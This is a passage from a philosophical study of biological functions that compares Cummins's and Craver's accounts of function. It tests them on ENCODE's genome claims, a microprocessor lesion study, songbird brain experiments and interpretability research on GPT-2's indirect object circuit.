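Craver's restriction to mechanisms rules out some of the capacities that investigators could explain under Cummins's account, but they still choose among the rest. *Functions and Causal Roles* therefore treats Craver's account as a more sophisticated causal role theory, in which a part's function is still its contribution to an effect that researchers find especially interesting.

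Craver called this position perspectivalism in *Functions and Mechanisms*. He held that the world contains causes and effects, but that no set of functions is correct independently of anyone's purposes.

The choice of which effect to study influences what investigators look for. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* gives the example of Galen, who thought the heart moves clean blood past blood carrying waste. He therefore took the wall down the middle of the heart to be a filter. Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and paid attention to its muscle. But the wall of a healthy adult heart does not let blood through, so Galen was wrong about it whatever he wanted to explain. An investigator's interests can determine which effect to study, but not whether a part contributes to it.

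### Mechanisms for disease

In *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, Garson (2013) argues that perspectivalism allows mechanisms for too many things. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system disrupts the receptors through which muscles respond to nerves, and the muscles weaken or stop working. If researchers wanted to explain the paralysis, Craver's account would let them call the receptors part of a mechanism for paralysis, and even say that the receptors' function is to cause paralysis. Garson says instead that the receptors belong to a mechanism for contracting muscles, and that paralysis results when something disrupts that mechanism.

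In what Garson calls the functional sense of "mechanism", an item is part of a mechanism for some activity only if that activity is its function. For example, a dolphin's fin can tangle the animal in a net, but biologists do not usually call the fin a mechanism for getting caught. "Function" here has to mean something stricter than a contribution to whatever interests researchers. It could mean what selection favoured, what helps the organism now, or, for artefacts, what a designer intended.

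Cummins's three measures of a worthwhile analysis do not exclude the cases that worry Garson. In an embryo, the neural tube develops into the brain and spinal cord. If it does not close properly, the baby can be born without most of its brain. An account of how this happens would involve many organised steps, each very different from the result, so it could score well on all three measures. Yet nobody thinks the neural tube is for producing this outcome.

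Garson claims that biologists and doctors commonly use the functional sense of "mechanism", and that it helps them connect what they know about a disease with what they know about the healthy organ. There are apparent exceptions, such as when cancer researchers describe a mechanism by which some tumours change which proteins they make and so resist immune therapy. Garson replies that this resistance has a function for the tumour, but not for the patient. This reply is plausible for tumours, but it would not work for hardened arteries, which have no interests of their own.

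Garson and Craver can accept the same causal account of what antibodies do to receptors. They disagree about whether the healthy case should set the standard for describing the diseased one. Garson thinks it should, which is sensible in medicine, but he does not claim that his is the only legitimate sense of "mechanism".

But this proposal cannot make Craver's functions less dependent on interests. If we have to know a part's function before we can say which mechanism it belongs to, we cannot also define its function as its place in a mechanism. Garson sees that the stricter sense of "mechanism" needs a stricter theory of function, and rules out the causal role theory and Craver's version of it as candidates.

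### Whether levels depend on perspective too

Mechanists usually describe mechanisms as nested, with muscle cells inside the heart and the heart inside the circulatory system. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver cannot treat functions as a matter of perspective and still hold that these levels exist independently of perspective.

The argument begins with how mechanists identify levels. Craver and Bechtel had denied that causes operate between a whole and its own parts, so things that interact causally belong on the same level. But a system contains countless interactions, and investigators choose which ones matter by deciding what each part takes in and puts out, which is a way of giving it a function. This decision also fixes what counts as a part one level down or a whole one level up, so levels depend on a perspective if functions do.

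Gears and springs seem the natural parts of a grandfather clock because we have timekeeping in mind. Someone might object that we can see them without knowing what a clock is for, but we could equally divide the clock into its left and right halves, or into wood and metal. If we used the clock as a doorstop, its weight would matter instead of the division between gears and springs.

The paper's main example comes from neuroscience. In ordinary signalling, one neuron affects another across a synapse, so the two neurons are on the same level. In *ephaptic coupling*, the electric field produced by a group of neurons affects the firing of a single neuron. Researchers have observed slow waves of activity spreading through brain tissue that they had cut to rule out synaptic transmission, and they used a computer model to explain the spread by such a field. According to the paper, the field is on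 a higher level than the neurons that generate it, because it consists in their coordinated activity, but on the same level as the neuron it affects. If two neurons are connected by a synapse, and one also helps to generate a field that affects the other, they are on the same level for synaptic signalling and on different levels for ephaptic coupling.

This example depends on treating the field as composed of the neurons. One could more naturally say that the neurons' electrical currents *cause* the field, as a current in a wire causes a magnetic field around it. The neurons, the field and the affected neuron would then all interact on one level, and the two sets of levels would not conflict.

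Even if they did conflict, this might not be much of a problem for Craver. The paper defines realism about levels as the view that once we specify a mechanism, there is a fact about its levels. Synaptic signalling and ephaptic coupling are different mechanisms, and each could have its own levels as a matter of fact. The argument succeeds against the stronger view that one hierarchy is correct for a piece of brain tissue whatever we want to explain about it. The paper acknowledges that the argument does not challenge the entities or their interactions.

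### Objective functions, and too many of them

A similar answer may be available for functions. John Searle argued in 1995 that functions exist only because we value things such as survival. He wrote that if we thought glorifying God with thumping noises was the most important thing in the world, thumping would be the heart's function and noisier hearts would be better.

Weber (2017), in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, replies that Searle confused whether a statement is true with whether it is worth knowing. Weber adds an explicit place for a *goal state*, so that a statement of function has the form

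F(x, G, s, φ): with respect to goal state G, the function of x in s is to φ

The claim that x's function in s is to φ, relative to a goal state G, is true if and only if s's having G depends on x's φ-ing. The goal state can be a capacity of a subsystem, as in Cummins, or the fitness of the whole organism. It can also be the fitness of the organism's ancestors, as long as selection for the activity explains why the part is there today. Without a goal state, the claim is neither true nor false, like "Leeds is north of". Once the goal state is specified, the claim's truth doesn't depend on what we value. The circulation of blood depends on the heart's pumping whether or not we value circulation, just as Leeds is north of London whether or not anyone cares about Leeds.

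Weber is right about this, and the point applies to both Cummins and Craver, because an investigator can choose a question without making up the answer. This also removes much of the apparent disagreement between Weber and Craver. Craver can accept that the heart really contributes to circulation, and Weber can accept that nothing in nature makes circulation the only goal worth asking about.

Weber's account implies a vast number of functions. The heart really does have the function of thumping with respect to the noise of the circulatory system, and the neural tube has functions with respect to some terrible outcomes. Weber accepts all of them but says that only a few are scientifically significant. He has answered Searle's objection that functions are not objective. Critics such as Garson, however, want a reason to say that pumping is *the* function of the heart, and adding more objective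 functions does not provide one.

Under Weber's condition, as under Nagel's, the left kidney also seems to have no function. Weber admits that the account as stated is vulnerable to the problem of functional equivalents, mentioning patients on dialysis, but leaves the solution for elsewhere. Cummins's original formula does not have this difficulty.

In 2026, Weber again defended the view that causal role functions can be objective features of organisms, this time with a different account of how functions are relative to interests. Weber connects the subject with coherence, which might help reduce the number of functions. The heart's pumping supports circulation, which supplies the lungs and muscles, and these keep the heart supplied with oxygen. Its thumping has no comparable place in that network. We could therefore prefer the set of functions that fits together best across the whole organism.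 But we would still have to choose what counts as the whole, since a tumour's activities may fit together well if we treat the tumour as the whole, and a worker bee's sting makes much more sense as part of the hive than as part of the bee, which often dies from using it.

### Goals that belong to organisms

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define a biological function as a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Biologists do not choose these goals, because a population of organisms has to pursue them to continue existing. Neurons transmit signals and give off heat, but only transmitting signals counts as their function, because the heat is a by-product that does not contribute to these goals.

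The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. Suppose someone with a headache goes out to buy painkillers, and a bomb destroys their office while they are away. Protecting people from bombs is still not a function of headaches, because headaches do not regularly do this.

A bacterium's new capacity to digest a sugar can have this kind of function as soon as it helps the bacterium survive, whereas a selected effect function requires a history of natural selection. The account also gives a standard for malfunction that does not depend on what is common. Hardened arteries malfunction because they carry blood less well than survival requires, even in a population where most old people have them. The gut is not malfunctioning when digestion slows during hard exercise, because the organism has a limited supply of blood and the muscles need it more.

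Dong and Piccinini regard Brandon Conley as an ally. He argued in 2023 that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. Conley keeps the causal role theory and, like Craver before him, judges a broken part by comparing it with others of its type. This explains well why one failing heart among many healthy ones is malfunctioning, but if all hearts began to fail together, only the appeal to survival would clearly explain why they were malfunctioning.

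The weakest of the four goals is helping others, who for Dong and Piccinini can include members of other species. An antelope's muscles regularly feed lions, but feeding lions is not their function. Dong and Piccinini can reply that antelopes do not spend energy to feed lions. That seems right, but then we need to know what an organism is pursuing, not just which outcomes it regularly helps bring about.

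Another doubt is where the standard comes from. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that an earlier version of the account, which Piccinini developed with Corey Maley, only moves the difficulty from functions to goals. It may be an objective fact that pigeons would die out if they stopped reproducing, but we need a further step to conclude that a pigeon's organs *ought* to contribute to reproduction. Cummins's example of pigeons that no longer benefit from flying is also a problem for the account, since their wings would lose the function of enabling flight.

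Dong and Piccinini therefore describe a notion of function that matters in medicine and physiology, where people want to know whether an organ is doing its job, but they have not replaced the notion that anatomists use. Their proposal also does not help us choose between Cummins and Craver. We could require that the containing system's capacity serve survival and still identify the part's function either with its own capacity alone or with that capacity and its place in the mechanism. Piccinini and Craver, who made the mechanism sketch argument together, have come to disagree about goals. Piccinini holds that organisms have goals whatever we think, while Craver holds that investigators supply them.

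## 2012 to 2024: function claims checked in genomes, brains and a microchip

The heart's function is already known, so it is a poor test of how well we can discover unknown functions. Biologists and neuroscientists usually measure an effect and infer a function from it, often with no independent way to check the result. Since 2012, researchers have found ways to check a few of these inferences.

### The 80 percent claim

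Only about 1.2 percent of the human genome codes for proteins. From the 1970s, many biologists called most of the rest "junk DNA", meaning roughly DNA that neither codes for proteins nor helps control the DNA that does. In 2012, *Science* published a news article announcing a "eulogy for junk DNA". The article was about ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the functional parts of the genome.

*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) combined 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein, or showed a "reproducible biochemical signature", such as a protein binding to it. By this standard, about 80 percent of the genome had a function.

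| What the consortium detected | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the activities below, in at least one type of cell | 80.4% |
| Copying of the DNA into RNA (transcription) | 62% |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around | 56.1% |
| DNA packed loosely enough for other proteins to reach it | 15.2% |
| Binding by proteins that regulate genes | 8.1% |

The categories overlap, and one activity in one type of cell was enough to count. Adding another assay or type of cell can therefore raise the total but not lower it. The consortium also cited estimates that natural selection removes harmful mutations from only 3 to 8 percent of the genome. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives a range of 3 to 15 percent from such studies.

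One early critic, Doolittle (2013), asked in *Is junk DNA bunk?* how many of ENCODE's elements we should expect in genomes much larger than ours. Lungfish have dozens of times as much DNA as humans, while the Japanese pufferfish has an eighth as much as humans but roughly as many protein-coding genes. If lungfish have about as many elements as we do, the rest of their DNA is probably junk, or at least does not carry information. If they have dozens of times as many, either lungfish are far more complex than people, they spread the same work over much more DNA, or ENCODE's definition includes many things that biologists would not normally call functional.

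Dan Graur and colleagues made a simpler objection in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). Cells copy all their DNA before they divide. Copying is a reproducible biochemical event, so by ENCODE's standard 100 percent of the genome should have counted as functional.

In *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended the high figure. They pointed out that some large genomes arose when whole sets of chromosomes were duplicated, although this leaves open whether the organism needs all the copies. Their argument about selection is stronger. To estimate how much DNA selection has preserved, biologists need to know how fast DNA changes without selection. They often estimate this rate from the remains of transposable elements, sequences that spread by being copied around the genome. If some of these remains have functions, the estimated rate is wrong.

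### Whether ENCODE found causal roles

Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, thought the ENCODE consortium had made two mistakes. The first was the fallacy Hempel had found in functional explanations. Genes that matter to the organism are transcribed and bind proteins, but it does not follow that any DNA with these properties matters, especially because molecules in a cell often meet by accident. The second was to confuse two senses of "function". Calling DNA junk denies that it has a selected effect function, whereas ENCODE had used the causal role sense. For example, certain repeated sequences have a causal role in Huntington's disease, but nobody thinks selection favoured them for causing it.

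Some philosophers accepted this description of ENCODE and saw nothing wrong with it. In *Junk or Functional DNA?* (2014), Pierre-Luc Germain, Emanuele Ratti and Federico Boem argued that medical researchers want to know what DNA does, whether or not selection favoured it. They took the 80 percent claim to mean that most of the genome is biochemically active and very likely has a causal role in something that matters to medicine.

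But by Cummins's formula, ENCODE had mostly not found causal role functions either, because the consortium's definition does not mention any capacity of a larger system that contains the DNA. ENCODE's data show that a piece of DNA can bind a certain protein. To say that binding is its function, we would also have to know which capacity of the cell the binding helps to explain. Germain and colleagues' reading is in effect a prediction that researchers will find such capacities for most of the genome.

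The prediction depends on how often DNA without any function shows the same activity. Suppose that a fraction s of the genome has a function, that a fraction a of this DNA is active in the assays, and that a fraction b of all the other DNA is active too. The active share of the genome is then

sa + (1 − s)b

and ENCODE measured it at about 0.8. If functional DNA is always active and other DNA never is, then a = 1, b = 0 and s = 0.8, so 80 percent of the genome is functional. But if b is 0.78, we would get almost the same measurement from a genome that is only 10 percent functional, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.8. In that genome, seven out of eight active stretches would have no function.

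So a claim about function based on activity needs a baseline, which here is the value of b. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes "junk" as a null hypothesis in genomics: biologists should assume a stretch of DNA has no function until they have evidence that it does. The consortium did use a good baseline for one of its measurements. Regulatory proteins bind to only some of the sites where the sequence allows it, and the consortium compared the bound sites with the unbound ones. The bound sites varied less, both between mammals and between people, which suggests that selection has preserved many of them. This is good evidence about binding sites, but they make up less than a tenth of the genome.

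### A human gene written backwards

In 2013 the biologist Sean Eddy proposed a more general baseline, which was to put very long pieces of random DNA into a cell and see what the cell does with them. Nobody could yet do this on the scale he had in mind. Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) reported a smaller version in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*. They built a back-to-front copy of about 101,000 bases of human DNA containing the gene *HPRT1*. Cells read a strand of DNA in only one direction, so the reversed copy no longer encoded the protein or the evolved signals that control the gene, but it kept the same proportions of the four bases and the same number of repeats.

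Yeast cells transcribed the reversed DNA about as much as their own gene-dense genome. Transcription began at roughly three times as many places per 100,000 bases in the reversed DNA as in the yeast's own. Camellato and colleagues then chose eight starting points, four in the reversed DNA and four in the forward version, and inserted a gene that the yeast needed to grow at each one. All eight strains grew, so the cells could make working proteins from transcription that began there. Other groups have found similar activity in yeast that carried random DNA, bacterial chromosomes, or a sequence written to store data. Transcription alone is therefore hardly any evidence of function in yeast.

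Mouse embryonic stem cells behaved very differently. They transcribed the forward version normally, and it could replace the mouse's own gene. Camellato and colleagues detected between zero and four fragments of RNA from the reversed version, compared with 10 to 30 from a typical gene-free stretch of mouse DNA of about the same length.

A side effect of the reversal might have explained why the cells did not transcribe the DNA. Mammalian DNA has few places where the base C is followed by G, and the reversal increased the number in this stretch from 1,202 to 4,499. Such pairs can attract a chemical mark associated with silent genes, and the reversed DNA did carry the mark. Camellato and colleagues therefore built a version of the reversed DNA without these pairs. It did not carry the mark, but the cells still did not transcribe it.

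The result from mice helps ENCODE's defenders more than its critics. If mammalian cells seldom transcribe meaningless DNA, b is low for transcription, and DNA that they transcribe heavily may well have a function, as Camellato and colleagues suggest. But they tested only embryonic stem cells, and a longer sequence might by chance have contained enough binding sites to start transcription. Reversed DNA is also a flawed baseline, because about half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, many of which had their own signals for starting transcription. Reversing a sequence destroys these signals, but in the real genome some may still work without doing anything for the organism.

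ENCODE counted certain marks, as well as transcription, as signs of function. One of the marks it had mapped in human cells also appeared on the reversed DNA in mouse cells, so parts of a reversed human gene would have a function in a mouse under the 2012 definition.

On Craver's account, a biologist who ascribes a function to a piece of DNA has to say which gene it affects, in which cells, at what stage and how. Showing that the piece lies near something active would not be enough, because almost all DNA does. The ENCODE consortium reported that 99 percent of the genome lies within 1,700 bases of some event it measured. If the consortium had required a mechanism for each piece, it could not have called anywhere near 80 percent of the genome functional, because nobody knew the mechanisms.

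ENCODE has since moved closer to Craver's standard. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, published in 2020, requires a functional element to specify a product or to have biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". This definition is better, but it will exclude meaningless activity only if researchers have evidence for the mechanistic role other than the activity itself.

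### The Donkey Kong transistor

Both sides could dispute every check on ENCODE because nobody has a complete list of what human DNA does. Engineers do have such a list for the MOS 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s for machines such as the Apple I. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of this chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They treated running the opening seconds of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour.

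One method was to damage a single part and see what the system could no longer do. Jonas and Kording took the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors, which are switches, and forced each one in turn to stay on. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw the first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
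| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

If these were neurons, someone might well conclude that some of the 186 were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the chip has no parts for particular games. Small groups of transistors form circuits that carry out simple logical operations, and these circuits combine into larger units, such as adders. A game is a program stored outside the processor, and the processor uses the same adders and registers for every game.

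A general-purpose part can seem to belong to one game. If a faulty transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 from the fours column to the eights column, the adder still gets 5 + 2 right, because the binary sum 0101 + 0010 = 0111 needs no carrying. But it computes 5 + 6, or 0101 + 0110, as 0011 (3) instead of 1011 (11). If *Donkey Kong* has to compute a sum like 5 + 6 before it draws its first picture, and the other games do not, only *Donkey Kong* will fail, even though the transistor contributes to carrying, which any program might use.

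The label also depends on which games the experimenters chose. If they had left out *Pitfall*, a transistor that stopped only *Pitfall* and *Donkey Kong* would have seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*. They considered a fourth game, *Asteroids*, but dropped it because it did not run reliably in the simulation. The 1,565 transistors that stopped no game may still be in use. Some may matter only later in a game or for programs that nobody ran, and forcing a transistor to stay on has little effect if it is nearly always on anyway.

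Cummins's account already gives a reason to reject the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The experiment shows that the chip cannot start the game when the transistor is stuck, which resembles Nagel's necessary condition. Cummins would also require an explanation of how the chip starts the game, in which the transistor has a simpler capacity of its own, such as switching a current. Describing the transistor as "for *Donkey Kong*" attributes the whole system's capacity to one part, so it would have no explanatory value by any of his three measures.

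Craver's account allows a more informative description, in which the transistor helps to carry a 1 between two particular columns whenever the chip adds. But Jonas and Kording already had much of the information about place and timing that Craver recommends. They knew every connection on the chip and could record every transistor at every moment. They applied standard methods to these data and found some real facts, such as that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results. They also got false results. Five transistors seemed to respond strongly to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although none was directly involved in producing it.

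Spatial and temporal data alone would therefore not have prevented the error. Investigators also have to know or guess what larger operation a part might contribute to. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them, and that damaging transistors would have been much more informative if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. Adding is a better choice of containing activity than playing *Donkey Kong* because engineers can explain it with a small circuit and then use it to explain how the chip runs every game. Craver leaves this choice to the investigator. Cummins's three measures offer some guidance, but no one could have used them to work out in advance that the chip should be searched for adders.

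### Silencing a brain area and removing it

Neurons, unlike transistors, adjust when one of their neighbours fails. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a particular pattern of movement, and the rats performed it much worse. When they silenced an area called Nif in songbirds, the birds' courtship songs deteriorated badly. Yet both skills survive or recover on their own after the corresponding area is permanently removed. If the area had been supplying something essential to the skill, removing it should have done at least as much harm as silencing it.

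Otchy and colleagues found an explanation in the birds. Nif sends signals to HVC, another area that controls song, so suddenly silencing Nif also disturbed HVC's activity. After they permanently removed Nif, HVC's activity and the song both returned to normal within days. This recovery is consistent with how neurons tend to become more excitable when they lose some of their usual input.

A model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a neuron in HVC fires whenever its total input reaches 10 units. Nif supplies a steady 4 units, and other neurons supply an input that varies between 3 and 8 and contains the pattern of the song. The neuron therefore fires whenever the varying input is at least 6. Without Nif, the total never goes above 8, so the neuron stops firing and the pattern is lost. If the neuron's threshold then falls from 10 to 6 over several days, the neuron fires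 at the same moments as before. In this model, Nif never contributed to the pattern, even though silencing it abolished the song.

Cummins's formula allows Nif to have either of two functions in singing. It might supply part of the song's pattern, or it might keep HVC active enough to produce the pattern. Either capacity would help explain how an intact bird sings. The formula does nothing to prevent the mistake of inferring the first function from an experiment that fits both equally well.

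Craver's account requires us to choose between them, because we must say what Nif contributes to HVC and when. Knowing that Nif is connected to HVC would not settle this. Neither would the first experiments in the 2021 version of Craver's test, because silencing Nif spoils the song, and if Nif is active while the bird sings, it meets the activation condition too. Researchers have to examine the effect on the next stage, as Otchy and colleagues did with HVC. Anyone trying to describe a mechanism would naturally do this, so the mechanistic account would probably have helped prevent the error.

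Permanent removal can mislead in the opposite way, by making it seem that Nif contributes nothing to singing. The birds' recovery a week after surgery shows only that the rest of the brain can manage without Nif once it has had time to adjust, just as a person can manage with one kidney. To learn what Nif was doing before the surgery, we would need to record what it sends to HVC in an intact bird, and to replace its signals with a steady input of the same average strength. If the song survived the replacement, Nif's contribution would be to keep HVC active, but if the song lost particular notes, some of the pattern would have to come from Nif.

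## 2020 to 2026: researchers assign roles to parts of trained networks

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial neural network, record every unit, change any signal and run the same input again. They can replace a part's signals with a steady input of the same average strength in a few lines of code, which is hard to do with a brain area in a bird. Since 2020, they have used this access to assign functions to parts that no engineer designed.

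### Curve detectors and induction heads

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. It claimed that some neurons in an early layer detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and that each of these neurons responds to curves in one orientation.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern how the neurons respond to images. When a computer adjusts a picture to excite one of the neurons, the picture turns into curves. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves, and so do the artificial images that excite it. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started. These four arguments support an isolated description. Two more place the neurons in a mechanism by showing that they combine the outputs of line detectors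 and simpler curve detectors, and that later neurons use their output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand and got a similar detector.

In language models, the best-known early claim is about *induction heads*. An attention head "attends" to a position when it takes a large share of its information from there. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the word that followed "cat" last time, and raises the logit for "sat". It can find "sat" because a head in an earlier layer has stored at that position the information that the previous word was "cat".

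Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words). When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it before and raises that following token's logit. This definition describes a capacity that researchers can test without knowing what the network uses it for.

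Olsson and colleagues then suggested that induction heads play a much larger role, accounting for most *in-context learning*, meaning that a model predicts words late in a text better than words near the beginning. They studied 34 models and removed heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed at the same point in training as in-context learning improved sharply, and removing them from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

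Later work supports a substantial role for induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing just 1 percent of these heads made models much worse at learning a task from a few examples. Blocking the heads' characteristic attention pattern did about as much harm.

The copying half of the definition has proved less distinctive. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model's copying ability declined almost steadily from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that an induction head is only one component in the path from input to output. A complete explanation would need to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern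 and how it turns attention into a prediction.

### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs one small task, from input to output. GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They called this task *indirect object identification*.

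Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of only about 80 percent, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the name has a higher logit than every other word.

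Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Researchers number heads by layer and position, starting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, which is John in this sentence.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the previous word was "John" |
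| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and supply similar information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Bring this information from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
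| Backup name mover heads | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Copy names when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the remaining one. It uses the output of the induction heads to locate the first "John", and does not need them to predict "went", the word they attend to. The heads have the same capacity here as in the sentence about the cat, but a different role.

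The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information: the repeated name, and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by replacing the heads' activity with recordings from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99n

where p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if the two names' positions are swapped, and n is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With the right name but swapped positions, the formula gives about −1.3. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The name movers therefore avoid "John" mainly because of where it is in the sentence.

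### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching could not show which heads affect the output directly, because a change to one head also affects every later head that uses its output. They therefore devised *path patching*, which measures a head's effect along one route. The target can be the final output or one of the inputs to a later head. The procedure is as follows:

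1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Store the activity of every head.
2. Run the original again, but give the head under study its activity from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its original activity, and record what the target would now receive.
3. Run the original a last time, give the target this recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.
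4. Compare the logit difference with the usual one, and average the change over many sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route through them. Suppose that replacing head A's activity in the ordinary way lowers the logit difference by 1.5. If path patching from A to the output has no effect, but path patching from A to head B lowers the difference by 1.5, then A affects the logit difference only through B.

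Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output. Replacing the activity of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 along the direct path to the output sharply lowered the logit difference, and the researchers called these heads name movers.

The researchers then looked for what the name movers depend on. A head compares a *query* from its current position with a *key* from each available position to determine where it attends, and it brings over a *value* from the positions it attends to. Path patching to the name movers' queries led to the S-inhibition heads. Path patching to those heads' values led to duplicate token heads and induction heads, and path patching to the induction heads' keys led to the previous token heads.

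### How much the circuit recovers

To test whether these heads are enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of the attention heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They did not replace the activity of the layers of ordinary neurons. Averaging keeps what these sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes what varies between them. The logit difference fell only from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of it.

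This score does not establish that the list of parts is complete, because a simpler circuit made up of 13 of the same heads came within 0.1 of the full model. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the results. The results stayed similar when they removed randomly chosen heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by as much as 3.09, most of the original effect.

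Their explanation also leaves out the ordinary neurons, which process one position at a time. Removing these neurons from every layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so they matter, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what they do.

The best evidence for the circuit may be that Wang and colleagues used it to predict a mistake. If the model finds the recipient by discarding the name that appears twice, it should have trouble when both names appear twice. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. Adding a sentence about John instead did not cause this problem.

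### The function of head 9.9

Cummins's formula applies to head 9.9 without much difficulty. The containing system s is GPT-2 small, and its capacity ψ is to complete such sentences with the recipient's name. The component x is head 9.9, and its capacity φ is to copy names, in the sense of raising the logit of whichever name it attends to. The analysis A is the account of finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. The causal role function is then:

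*Relative to this analysis of how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, the function of head 9.9 is to copy the name it attends to into the output.*

Head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to, and other heads largely determine which name that is. It would be a mistake to say that the head's function is to identify the indirect object, because that would attribute the whole circuit's capacity to one part, as with the *Donkey Kong* transistor. Copying a name is much simpler than working out who received the drink, so the analysis does well on Cummins's measures.

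Craver's account requires the head's place and timing too. Its mechanistic role function is:

*At the final position, after the S-inhibition heads have altered its query, head 9.9 attends to the name that appears only once and, together with heads 9.6 and 10.0, raises that name's logit.*

This description is already contextual. A shorter contextual description would be that the head delivers the recipient's name to the output. The isolated description is that the head takes in a query and a set of keys and values, attends to the positions whose keys best match the query, and writes an output that raises the logits of the names at those positions.

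The constitutive description is about the head's weights. Write x for the activity at the final position and xⱼ for the activity at position j. Apart from some rescaling, the head computes

aⱼ = softmax(xᵀ W_QK xⱼ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The first line scores each position and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The second adds up what the head takes from each position. So the matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it writes.

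The experiments support some parts of these statements better than others.

| Claim | Which account needs it | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to | Both | When the researchers applied W_OV to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head | Strong |
| Its copying helps to produce the right answer | Both | Path patching to the output lowers the logit difference; removing the head from the circuit lowers it by 0.36 | Strong |
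| It attends to the recipient's name | Craver's | The name movers give that name 59 percent of their attention on average | Strong on average |
| The S-inhibition heads influence where it attends | Craver's | Path patching from them to the name movers' queries moves attention towards the first "John" | Strong, though their own attention remains unexplained |
| It acts after the S-inhibition heads | Craver's | Layers 7 and 8 come before layer 9 | Certain |
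| W_QK and W_OV carry out the selecting and copying | Craver's constitutive description | The researchers tested W_OV directly; the evidence about W_QK comes from where the head attends | Strong for copying, indirect for selecting |
| The analysis explains the whole capacity | Both, for a complete explanation | The circuit recovers 87 percent, but fails the hardest tests and leaves out the neurons | Partial |

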